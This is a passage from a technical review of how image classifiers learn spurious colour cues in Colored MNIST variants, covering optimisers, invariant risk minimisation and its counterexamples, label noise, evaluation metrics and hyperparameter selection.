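To explain the difference, Vasudeva and colleagues split the training images into principal components, which are the main patterns of variation in the data. The strongest components corresponded to colour, while the shape of the digit was in weaker ones. Ordinary gradient descent learns strong components first. In a simplified linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the weight on component *c* after *t* steps is approximately

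$$w_c(t) = w_c^{*}\left(1-e^{-\eta s_c t}\right)$$

where *s*_c is the strength of the component, η is the step size and *w*_c* is the final weight. If colour is ten times as strong as shape, shape takes ten times as many steps to reach the same fraction of its final weight.

Muon works on whole matrices of weights. It breaks each update into separate directions and gives them all about the same size, so that strong directions no longer dominate. In the idealised version that Vasudeva and colleagues analysed, every weight grows at the same speed until it reaches its final value:

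$$w_c(t) = \min\left(\eta t,\; w_c^{*}\right)$$

Both rules end at the same solution in this model, so the idealised version of Muon has an advantage only if training stops early. The theory is also about classes of unequal size, and Vasudeva and colleagues extend it to colour by analogy. The coloured digits support the analogy, but Muon is not the only optimiser with this advantage. Vasudeva and colleagues also used a related dataset, in which they paired pictures of cars and trucks with digits that matched the label 95% of the time. Muon learned to use the vehicles sooner than Adam, a widely used optimiser, but Adam eventually did about as well. Both did better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form for neural networks.

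*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) also compares Adam with SGD on these paired images, at rates of 95% and 99%. Adam gave significantly higher accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle, with two network sizes.

The choice of optimiser can also change how well a debiasing method appears to work. Bahng and colleagues cite results in which replacing Adam with its variant AdamP raised their method's unbiased accuracy from 63.0% to 70.9% when the cue was tied to the label at a rate of 0.997.

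### When the cue always matches

At a bias rate of 1, there are no conflicting images, so nothing in the data favours shape over colour. Kim and colleagues call learning from such data an ill-posed problem, meaning it has more than one valid solution.

A second experimenter who wanted the network to name the colour, using the numbers 0 to 9 as codes for the ten colours, would have exactly the same images and labels. A training method that sees only the data can't know which task it has been given. Let *a* be the resulting network's accuracy at naming digits and *c* its accuracy at naming colours, both on an unbiased test set. The two tasks have the same answer for a tenth of the images and different answers for the rest, so

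$$a + c \leq 2(0.1) + 0.9 = 1.1$$

A network that identifies 98% of the digits correctly can therefore identify at most 12% of the colours correctly. No method can do well on both tasks, and a method that does well on digits must rely on shape rather than colour because of something other than the data.

Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, reported accuracies of 98.82% with coloured backgrounds and 98.86% with coloured strokes at a rate of 1. Their reason for preferring shape was an assumption that the unwanted feature is easier to learn. They used it as follows:

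1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the code. Because the classifier is simple, they expect it to rely on colour.
3. Change each code in small steps until the small classifier is as uncertain as possible about the label.
4. Turn the changed codes back into images, keep the original labels, and train a larger network on the result.

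If the small classifier relies on colour, the third step scrambles the colour and leaves most of the shape intact, so the larger network has to use the shape. This also requires a code that keeps colour and shape reasonably separate. Darlow and colleagues found that when the strokes were coloured, the changes began to affect the digits themselves, particularly the 9s.

Standard training scored 0.00% and 0.01% on the same tests. Darlow and colleagues describe the test colours as random, but a network that followed random colours would be right about 10% of the time. The near-zero scores suggest that the test colours never matched the label. On the original black-and-white digits, their method scored 95.4% after training on coloured backgrounds and 98.3% after training on coloured strokes.

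To support their assumption, Darlow and colleagues marked one pixel in the top row of each MNIST image, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. They tracked how strongly the training error responded to the marked pixels and to the rest of the image. The rest of the image had more influence at first, but the marked pixels overtook it after about 230 training steps, and the network ended up no better than chance on the test set. This shows that a network can come to rely on an easy feature over harder ones, but not that the easy feature is always unwanted. If the second experimenter used the same method to train a network to name colours, the method would remove the feature they wanted.

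Kim and colleagues chose between colour and shape more directly, by specifying colour as the feature their training method should ignore. The preference for shape therefore came from a person who knew the purpose of the task.

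## What label noise and separate environments add

When the cue always matches the label, the experimenter has to supply the preference for shape. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to get it from the data. They split the training images into two groups, called environments, and tied colour to the label more tightly in one than in the other. The training method is told which environment each image belongs to, so it can detect that the link between colour and label varies between environments while the link between digit and label stays the same.

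Giving a quarter of the images wrong labels also makes the digit a worse guide to the label than the colour, unlike in the ten-class datasets.

### Building Colored MNIST (Arjovsky)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, in training and at test.
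3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) uses the same procedure, with 25,000 images in each training environment, each shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

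A classifier that uses only the colour is right on 80% of the first environment and 90% of the second, or 85% overall. In the test environment it is right 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time everywhere, because step 2 is the same in all three environments.

Using both does not help in training. When the digit and the colour point to different labels, the colour is right with probability

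$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.85}{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15} \approx 0.65$$

so the most accurate rule always follows the colour. Unlike in the ten-class datasets, learning to read the digit cannot correct the errors of a colour-only rule, so more data or a better network would not move standard training away from colour.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. If the experimenter drew the colour from the preliminary label rather than the final one, it would match the final label in only 65% and 70% of the training images, less often than the digit does. It would also give no information about the final label beyond what the digit gives. The colour is useful in training because it carries information about which labels are wrong.

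### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to test their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It treats a network as two parts: a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

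Here *R*ᵉ is the average error in environment *e*. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best classifier should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the digit, the best classifier should be 75% confident in both, so the condition holds.

This problem is hard to solve because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the condition with a penalty:

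$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Φ is now the whole network, and *w* is a single number that multiplies its output. *w* stays at 1, but the penalty measures how steeply the error in each environment would change if *w* moved slightly. If the slope is zero, making all the predictions a little more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

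This example uses labels of +1 and −1 and measures error as half the squared difference between output and label. If a network reads only the colour and outputs *c* or −*c*, the slope is *c*(*c* − 0.6) in the first environment and *c*(*c* − 0.8) in the second, where 0.6 and 0.8 are the share of matching colours minus the share of mismatches. Both slopes are zero only if *c* = 0, which means the network outputs 0 for every image. If the network reads only the digit, the slope is *c*(*c* − 0.5) in both environments, so the penalty is zero when *c* = 0.5.

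Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

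The network trained the standard way scored more than 85% on the training images. No rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85%, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. At test, IRM came within about 6 points of the model trained on grey images, but this comparison favours IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to choose its hyperparameters.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also checks whether a given output of the IRM network corresponded to the same label probabilities in every environment. It nearly did, except at the most extreme outputs. The paper suggests that too few images had such outputs for the penalty to work well there.

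"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that IRM finds the right features for certain linear problems if there are enough sufficiently different environments, but it does not extend the proof to neural networks. It also raises the possibility that some predictors might satisfy IRM's penalty and fit the training data well while still depending on the cue.

### A counterexample with two bits

Such predictors exist, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows by reducing coloured digits to a problem small enough to solve exactly. The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input *X*₁ represents the digit and differs from *Y* with probability α. The input *X*₂ represents the colour and differs from *Y* with probability β, which depends on the environment. In Arjovsky's dataset, α is 0.25, and β is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training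 environments and 0.9 at test.

With squared error, the best prediction for each combination of inputs is the average label of the training examples that have it. The average β in training is 0.15. If digit and colour both indicate +1, standard training predicts

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85 - 0.25 \times 0.15}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.600}{0.675} \approx 0.889$$

If the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1, it predicts

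$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.15 - 0.25 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.85} = \frac{-0.100}{0.325} \approx -0.308$$

The second prediction is negative, so the model gives the colour more weight than the digit. IRM predicts 0.5 or −0.5 depending only on the digit. Its loss in the test environment is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for standard training, which is nearly twice the 0.5 that a model would get by always predicting 0. The linear form of IRM, which requires the slopes in IRMv1 to be exactly zero, finds the same solution as IRM.

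Kamath and colleagues then reduced the label noise to 10% and set β to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. The digit now predicted the label better than the colour did, with 90% accuracy compared with 80% and 75%. The test environment still had β = 0.9.

| | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
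| True IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

True IRM, which allows any classifier on top of the features, again did not use colour. The linear form depended on colour more than standard training did. Raising λ increased IRMv1's dependence on colour, since it moved the solution away from that of standard training and towards that of the linear form.

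Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out why. Consider predictions of the form *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂, and let *a* = 1 − 2α. If the slope is zero in two environments with different values of β, subtracting one condition from the other leaves

$$2a\,w_1 w_2 = w_2$$

One way to satisfy this is *w*₂ = 0, which ignores the colour. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

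which uses it. With 25% label noise, *a* is 0.5 and the number under the root is negative, so the second kind of solution doesn't exist. With 10% noise, *a* is 0.8, and the solution that the linear form chooses is *w*₁ = 0.625 and *w*₂ ≈ 0.331. Solutions of this kind appear once the noise falls below about 14.6%.

The linear form allows this solution because two errors cancel. When digit and colour both indicate +1, the prediction is 0.956, but the correct averages in the two environments are about 0.946 and 0.929. When the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1, the prediction is 0.294, but the correct averages are about 0.385 and 0.5. The predictor is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. IRMv1 tests only whether multiplying every output by the same number would help. Here it wouldn't, because scaling the outputs to correct one error would make the other worse.

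Kamath and colleagues showed that adding environments does not solve the problem if β stays below 0.28 in all of them, because the linear form yields the same predictor however many there are.

The failure affects the methods' confidence but not their accuracy. All three follow the digit whenever it disagrees with the colour, so they would all classify 90% of test examples correctly. The effect was also weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random choices of hyperparameters and data split. In the original setting, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than standard training. In the 10% setting, the two were about equal, although the failure became more visible when the network processed the digit and the colour separately. With logistic loss, which is more usual for classification, the exact problem has the same flaw only below about 7.7%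 label noise, and the networks generally showed less of it.

Even so, IRMv1's advantage depended on the level of label noise, which had nothing to do with the method's purpose. Arjovsky and colleagues happened to choose a level at which the unwanted solutions don't exist. Their result showed that IRMv1 could work at that level, but not that it finds stable features in general.

Random variation in finite datasets causes another difficulty. With 25% noise and three environments, the linear form finds the solution that uses the digit. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise and colour rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate this variation, the only remaining solution was to predict 0 for everything. In practice, λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but not so large that training penalises chance differences between environments as if they were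 real.

### Changing the gap and the noise

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the settings of the coloured digits one at a time, averaging over ten runs. They first widened the gap between the two training environments' probabilities of a mismatched colour, keeping the average at 0.2. With no gap, no method could tell from the data that colour is less stable than shape. IRMv1's test accuracy rose above 50% once the gap reached 0.05, and with large gaps it came close to the 70.6% of a model trained on grey images.

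They then made the label noise differ between the environments, so that the link between digit and label was no longer perfectly stable either. The average noise stayed at 25%, and the colour rates stayed at 0.2 and 0.1. IRMv1 scored 70.4% when the noise differed by 0.05, compared with 66.2% when it was equal. At a difference of 0.1, where digit and colour varied equally, its accuracy was close to 50%. At larger differences, its accuracy fell towards that of standard training because the network relied increasingly on colour.

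IRMv1 favours whichever feature has the steadier link to the label across environments. The experimenter still makes shape that feature, by building environments in which only colour's link to the label varies.

The third change made the digit a better guide to the label than the colour. Choe and colleagues did this either by weakening the link between colour and label or by removing the label noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

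| Setting | Standard training | IRMv1 | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% label noise, colour matches in 55% and 65% of training images | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No label noise, colour matches in 80% and 90% of training images | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

With a weak colour cue, IRMv1 did as well as a model trained on grey images. Without label noise, it scored slightly below standard training, even though Choe and colleagues trained it for 20 times as many steps as usual. Both methods scored well below the grey-image model in this setting, so colour still hurt performance and IRMv1 did not correct for it.

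The two-class task was also easier for IRMv1 than a ten-class one. With ten digits, ten colours and 25% label noise, IRMv1 scored 58.6%, compared with 39.2% for standard training and 71.9% for the grey-image model. With two classes in the same series of experiments, it came within 4 points of the grey-image model.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) also tried IRM on different coloured digits and reports that it never did better than standard training, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. The paper used two labels, each with two colours, and divided the images into environments in two ways. In one of these, the ratio of a label's first colour to its second was 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM may have failed because the two labels had no colours in common. In that case, each colour would identify the label equally well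 in every environment, so nothing would lead IRM to reject it.

### Where the colour comes from

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked more generally when IRM should beat standard training. Their answer depends on how the colour came to be linked to the label, and they built four versions of the dataset to test it:

- **Colour from the label.** This is Arjovsky's original procedure.
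- **Colour from a confounder**, a hidden cause that affects both colour and label. Here it is the random flip in step 2. Green usually marks an image whose label is wrong, and red one whose label is right.
- **A mixture of the two.** The colour comes from the label in 80% of images and from the confounder in the rest.
- **Colour from selection.** Each digit gets a random colour, and the experimenter then discards most of the images whose colour does not match the label. The labels have no noise.

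In the confounded version, if the two classes are equally common, colour helps predict the label only when combined with the digit's shape. The best rule in training is to predict the label the shape indicates if the digit is red and the other label if it is green. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

Ahuja and colleagues trained both methods on between 1,000 and 60,000 images, with ten runs of each. The table gives accuracies in per cent, converted from the test errors they reported.

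| Source of the colour | Standard, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | Standard, 10,000 images | IRM, 10,000 images | Standard, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 |
| Confounder | 34.8 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| Mixture | 34.6 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Selection | 52.7 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |

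In the first three versions, IRM had no clear advantage over standard training with 1,000 images but a large one with 60,000. Standard training gained little or nothing from the extra data. In the selection version, both methods improved greatly with more data, and neither was consistently better.

The two versions differ in whether the label probabilities for a given image change between environments. In the original version, a red 3 has label 1 with probability 4/7 in the first environment, 3/4 in the second and about 0.04 at test. Standard training learns a probability between the first two, and more images only make that estimate more precise. In the selection version, a 3 has label 0 whatever its colour, and the environments differ only in how many red 3s they contain, which is called covariate shift. A network that reads digits perfectly is then right in every environment, and standard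 training can produce such a network without IRM. Ahuja and colleagues proved that under covariate shift the two methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data.

The last version's difference comes from whether the colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks, not from selection. Selecting images by their noisy final labels would produce a dataset with the same statistics as Arjovsky's, and Arjovsky's procedure without label noise gives the same statistics as Ahuja's selection version. Choe and colleagues had already run the noise-free procedure, and their scores of 92.7% and 91.0% are within a point of Ahuja's.

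This limits what Colored MNIST (Arjovsky) can represent. When people label photographs by looking at them, the label follows from the image in much the same way everywhere, so such datasets resemble the selection version. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar argument and expected standard training to do well in these cases. They contrasted them with X-rays labelled from a later biopsy, where the label does not come from the image. Ahuja and colleagues add that the environments must also overlap. If one contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches of them, their features may have so little in common that IRM has nothing to compare.

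### Label noise in current research

Recent methods get much closer to the 75% ceiling than IRM did. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares several of them on the two-class digits by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and colour where a model does worst. Standard training scored 3.4%, and a new method called POTER scored 72.5%. POTER is given more information than IRM, because it uses a small set of validation images with correct labels and recorded colours.

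The work is mainly about how label noise affects methods that use large errors to identify bias-conflicting images. These methods assume that a network that relies on the cue will make its worst mistakes on those images. Mislabelled images also produce large errors, so the methods may give extra weight to wrong labels.

The label noise in Arjovsky's digits is a mild test of this problem. Because the colour is based on the noisy label, wrong labels are equally common among images with matching and mismatching colours. If a method picks out the mismatches, 25% of the images it selects have wrong labels, the same share as in the whole dataset.

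The outcome is very different when somebody adds noise to a finished dataset. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label in about 5% of training images. Suppose that 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. A model that looked only at the background would make errors on the mislabelled images among the 95% and on the correctly labelled images among the 5%. The share of its errors that come from wrong labels would be

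$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.89$$

so only about one in nine of the images it got wrong would be the kind that the method is looking for.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting* tested this on Waterbirds with four methods. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the largest error. AFR retrains the last layer of the network with more weight on images with large errors. KNN-RAD first tries to correct labels by comparing each image with similar ones. POTER gives more weight to training images whose features resemble those of bias-conflicting validation images with the same label, and does not use errors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

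| Method | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

The four methods were within 3 points of one another on the original labels and more than 30 points apart at 30% noise. Noise confined to the two rare groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, hurt KNN-RAD even more. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong, it scored 7.5%, probably because most of the similar images it used also had wrong labels. POTER scored 78.3%, helped by validation images whose labels were all correct.

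## How results are scored and methods are tuned

The results of a comparison like the one between POTER and other methods also depend on which images are used for testing, which accuracy is reported, and which images are used to choose each method's settings. In one large comparison on Colored MNIST (Arjovsky), changing only the images used to choose settings raised IRM's accuracy on the reversed test from 10% to 59%.

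### Three kinds of test set

Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of bias-aligned images and a share *c* of bias-conflicting images. If the cue matches the label in a share *r* of the test images, the model's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}(r) = r\,a + (1-r)\,c$$

An in-distribution test set has the same *r* as the training data, an unbiased one has *r* = 1/*k* for *k* classes, and a reversed one has a lower *r* still. Accuracy on each set is therefore a weighted average of the same two numbers, which are the accuracy on images whose shortcut matches the label and the accuracy on images whose shortcut doesn't.

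A model that uses only colour has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, so its accuracy is *r*. The table compares its accuracy with that of other simple models, in per cent. The ten-class columns are for a bias rate of 0.99 in training and a reversed test set, in which the colour never matches the digit. The two-class columns use Arjovsky's settings, with the two training environments pooled.

| Model | Ten classes: in-distribution | Unbiased | Reversed | Two classes: in-distribution | Unbiased | Reversed |
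|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only colour | 99 | 10 | 0 | 85 | 50 | 10 |
| Guesses at random | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reads every digit correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Predicts the opposite of the colour | – | – | – | 15 | 50 | 90 |

A model must recognise the digits to score well on the unbiased test, but it can score well on the in-distribution test using colour alone. With ten classes, a model that relies only on colour scores about 10% on the unbiased test, the same as random guessing. The reversed test distinguishes the two because a model that relies on colour scores below chance on it.

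High scores on a reversed test set can mislead when there are only two classes. A model that predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates would score 90% on Arjovsky's test without using the digit's shape. Since a model that classifies every digit correctly by shape would score 75%, a result well above that suggests the model uses colour. With ten classes this strategy hardly works, because ruling out one digit leaves nine others.

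Scores on two test sets with different values of *r* are enough to calculate *a* and *c*. On images with coloured backgrounds, Clark and colleagues' standard network scored 95.5% in-distribution, where *r* is 0.9, and 67.8% on unbiased images, where *r* is 0.1. Solving the two equations gives an accuracy of about 99.0% on aligned images (*a*) and 64.3% on conflicting ones (*c*). Their debiasing method scored 93.9% in-distribution and 81.2% on unbiased images, which gives about 95.5% on aligned images and 79.6% on conflicting ones. The method therefore gained about 15 points on conflicting images and lost about 3 on aligned ones, but its in-distribution score was only 1.6 points lower.

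### Scores for the parts

The most detailed score is the 10 × 10 table that Bahng and colleagues report. Let *A*(*y*, *b*) be the accuracy on images of digit *y* with colour *b*, and b(*y*) the colour assigned to digit *y*. If every cell has the same number of test images, then

$$\text{unbiased} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{y,b} A(y,b) \qquad a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{y} A(y, b(y)) \qquad c = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{y}\sum_{b \neq b(y)} A(y,b)$$

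A model that classifies digits only by colour gets 100% in the ten cells of the digit-by-colour table where the colour matches the digit, and 0% in the other 90. The full table also shows where a partly biased model fails. An average accuracy of 70% across the 90 conflicting cells could mean 70% in each of them, or 100% in 63 and 0% in 27. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any cell, would be at most 70% in the first case and 0% in the second.

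Worst-group accuracy is noisy when there are many cells. With 100 test images per cell, a model with a true accuracy of 90% in every cell would still score around 82% in its worst cell by chance.

Shrestha and colleagues calculate the gap *a* − *c*, which they call the majority/minority difference, separately for each of their seven cues. A large gap shows that a model relies on the cue, but a gap of zero is less informative because a model that guesses at random also has no gap.

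In their 2022 evaluation, Lee and colleagues proposed the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a colour-reader gets 0 despite being right on every aligned image.

These scores can rank methods differently. For example, two hypothetical methods, P and Q, could have the same unbiased accuracy on a ten-class dataset with a bias rate of 0.99. Method P recognises digits fairly well but relies on colour, while method Q does not use colour but recognises digits less reliably.

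| Score (%) | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned images | 100 | 73 |
| Conflicting images | 70 | 73 |
| In-distribution | 99.7 | 73 |
| Unbiased | 73 | 73 |
| Reversed, colour never matches | 70 | 73 |
| Gap | 30 | 0 |
| Align-Conflict score | 82.4 | 73 |

Unbiased accuracy alone would hide the differences between P and Q. P has the better Align-Conflict score even though it does worse on conflicting images, because it does so much better on aligned ones. Q has the smaller gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. If the goal is to remove a model's dependence on colour, Q has succeeded, but it has also become worse at the task under ordinary conditions.

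Shrestha and colleagues also defined an accuracy with an adjustable weighting:

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{g} p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_{g} p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Here *g* is a group, such as green 3s, *p_g* is its share of the training distribution, and Acc_*g* is the accuracy on that group. At α = 1, each group is weighted by its share, which gives the in-distribution accuracy. At α = 0, all groups count equally. Negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias.

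For a single cue at Shrestha's bias rate of 0.7, each of the ten aligned groups makes up 7% of the training data and each of the 90 conflicting groups about 0.33%. The weight on aligned images then changes as follows:

| α | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on aligned images | 0.5% | 2.4% | 10% | 34% | 70% | 91% | 98% |

The result depends on how the experimenter defines the groups. With 100 groups, α = 0 gives the ordinary unbiased accuracy, and methods P and Q both score 73%. With two groups, aligned and conflicting, each group gets half the weight, and P scores 85% to Q's 73%. "Mean per group" accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same groups.

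### Reference points

Standard training is the lower reference for a debiasing method, but a gain over standard training means little without an upper reference. The two common upper references are a model trained on images without the cue and a model trained with help from someone who knows the cue.

Clark and colleagues used the second kind. They trained the main network in combination with their cue-only model to make the main network less likely to learn the cue again. They describe the result as an approximate upper bound for their own method, which runs without prior knowledge of the cue. The table gives unbiased accuracies in per cent. The last column is the method's gain divided by the difference between the two references.

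| Cue | Standard training | Clark's method | Cue known | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 80% |
| Patch | 58.5 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 110% |
| Split | 88.8 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 144% |

The method's raw gain was much larger on Background (13 points) than on Split (4 points). But standard training left little room for improvement on Split, and the method gained more there than the model trained with knowledge of the cue. The shares above 100% show that using this knowledge doesn't guarantee the best result, so this reference is not an upper bound.

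It also can't show how many of the remaining errors are due to the cue. On Patch, a model trained with every square coloured at random would help measure this, because its training set would have the same distracting squares and be just as small, but would not contain the cue.

Bassi and colleagues used a network trained without their white pixels as a reference of this kind, and it scored 98.5%. Their original ISNet also scored 98.5%, whether the pixels were in the usual positions, absent or misleading. A variant that measured the network's attention differently scored 94.9% in all three tests. Its identical scores show that it had stopped using the pixels, like the original, but without the reference they would not have shown that it was more than 3 points worse at reading digits.

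### Choosing settings with a tuning set

Most debiasing methods have settings that control how strongly they debias, from almost not at all upward. Experimenters train several versions and keep the one that does best on a tuning set, which they also use to decide when to stop training. If the tuning set has the same bias as the training data, they can end up discarding a less biased model in favor of a more biased one.

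Suppose the bias rate is 0.995 and there are two candidate models. The first predicts from colour and scores 99.5% on the tuning set. The second scores 97% because it classifies that share of digits correctly whatever their colour. The experimenter keeps the first because its tuning score is higher, though it would get 10% on an unbiased test set.

Lee and colleagues measured how the choice of selection score affects test accuracy on Colored MNIST (Lee). They trained models with nine methods, including standard training, and selected versions either by average accuracy on a biased tuning set or by the Align-Conflict score on the same images. The table gives the unbiased test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the nine methods.

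| Conflicting images in training | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32.0 | 41.3 |
| 1% | 45.6 | 55.6 |
| 2% | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| 5% | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 91.3 |

When the bias was strong, a better selection rule raised scores by 9 or 10 points without any change to the training methods. Many published gains are no larger than that, and earlier papers often didn't report their selection rule. Lee and colleagues reviewed four well-known methods, including Bahng's and one of their own, and found no description of how the settings had been chosen for three of them.

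The Align-Conflict score still requires someone to mark each tuning image as aligned or conflicting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though labelling a small tuning set is much less work than labelling the training set.

An unbiased tuning set avoids the preference for colour, but it shows the experimenter how each candidate behaves when colour no longer matches the digit, which is what the test is supposed to measure. A method that cannot tell colour from shape by itself may still score well because someone tried 50 settings and kept the one that happened to produce a model that relies on shape. In a real application, nobody may know which correlation will break, so they could not choose the setting this way.

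Clark and colleagues tuned on unbiased images and acknowledged that this was not ideal. For the digits, they had 1,000 such images per class, five times as many as they used for training. Their method trains a small network alongside a large one so that the small one absorbs the simple patterns, and a weight *w* controls how much the small network's own errors count. To limit how much information leaked from the unbiased data into this setting, they used *w* = 0.2 for all their experiments, which covered coloured digits, questions about images, pairs of sentences and animal photographs. Because these tasks are so different, a single value that works on all of them can't be closely fitted to any one.

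They compared this with an alternative that used adversarial training to keep the two networks from learning the same thing. No single setting of the alternative worked on every dataset, so they tuned it separately for each. It still did worse on all three digit cues, by 0.6 points on Background, 4 on Patch and 1 on Split. The tuning favoured the alternative, which makes the comparison more convincing.

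Shrestha and colleagues varied the tuning distribution to see how the test results changed. For each method, they trained nine models, one for each combination of three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They then used Acc(α) to select a model for each of seven values of α between −1 and 2. A robust method should give similar test results for every value of α.

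On Biased MNIST (Shrestha), a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ worked best for every method. Other combinations lowered accuracy on both common and rare groups, so the tuning distribution probably had little influence on which values were chosen. Results differed on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Three methods that use bias labels, including Group DRO, varied widely in their accuracy on blond men. IRM and another method varied least, but neither was better than standard training.

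Default settings can also fail to transfer. Learning from Failure has a setting, γ, that controls how strongly it exaggerates the bias in a helper network. With the published value of 0.7, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else. A value of 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy.

### DomainBed and the reversed test

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares 14 training methods under three selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on one of the methods, IRM. Their software, DomainBed, includes Colored MNIST (Arjovsky) with three environments, in which the colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Each environment serves as the test set once while the other two provide the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment,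 and repeated the whole study three times.

The rules differ in the images they use to pick one of the 20 models:

- **Training environments.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave one environment out.** Train on one of the two training environments, test on the other, swap them, and pick the settings with the best average.
- **Test environment.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment.

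The table gives test accuracies in per cent, first averaged over the three environments and then for the reversed one alone.

| Selection rule | Standard, average | IRM, average | Standard, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Leave one environment out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 | 28.7 | 58.5 |

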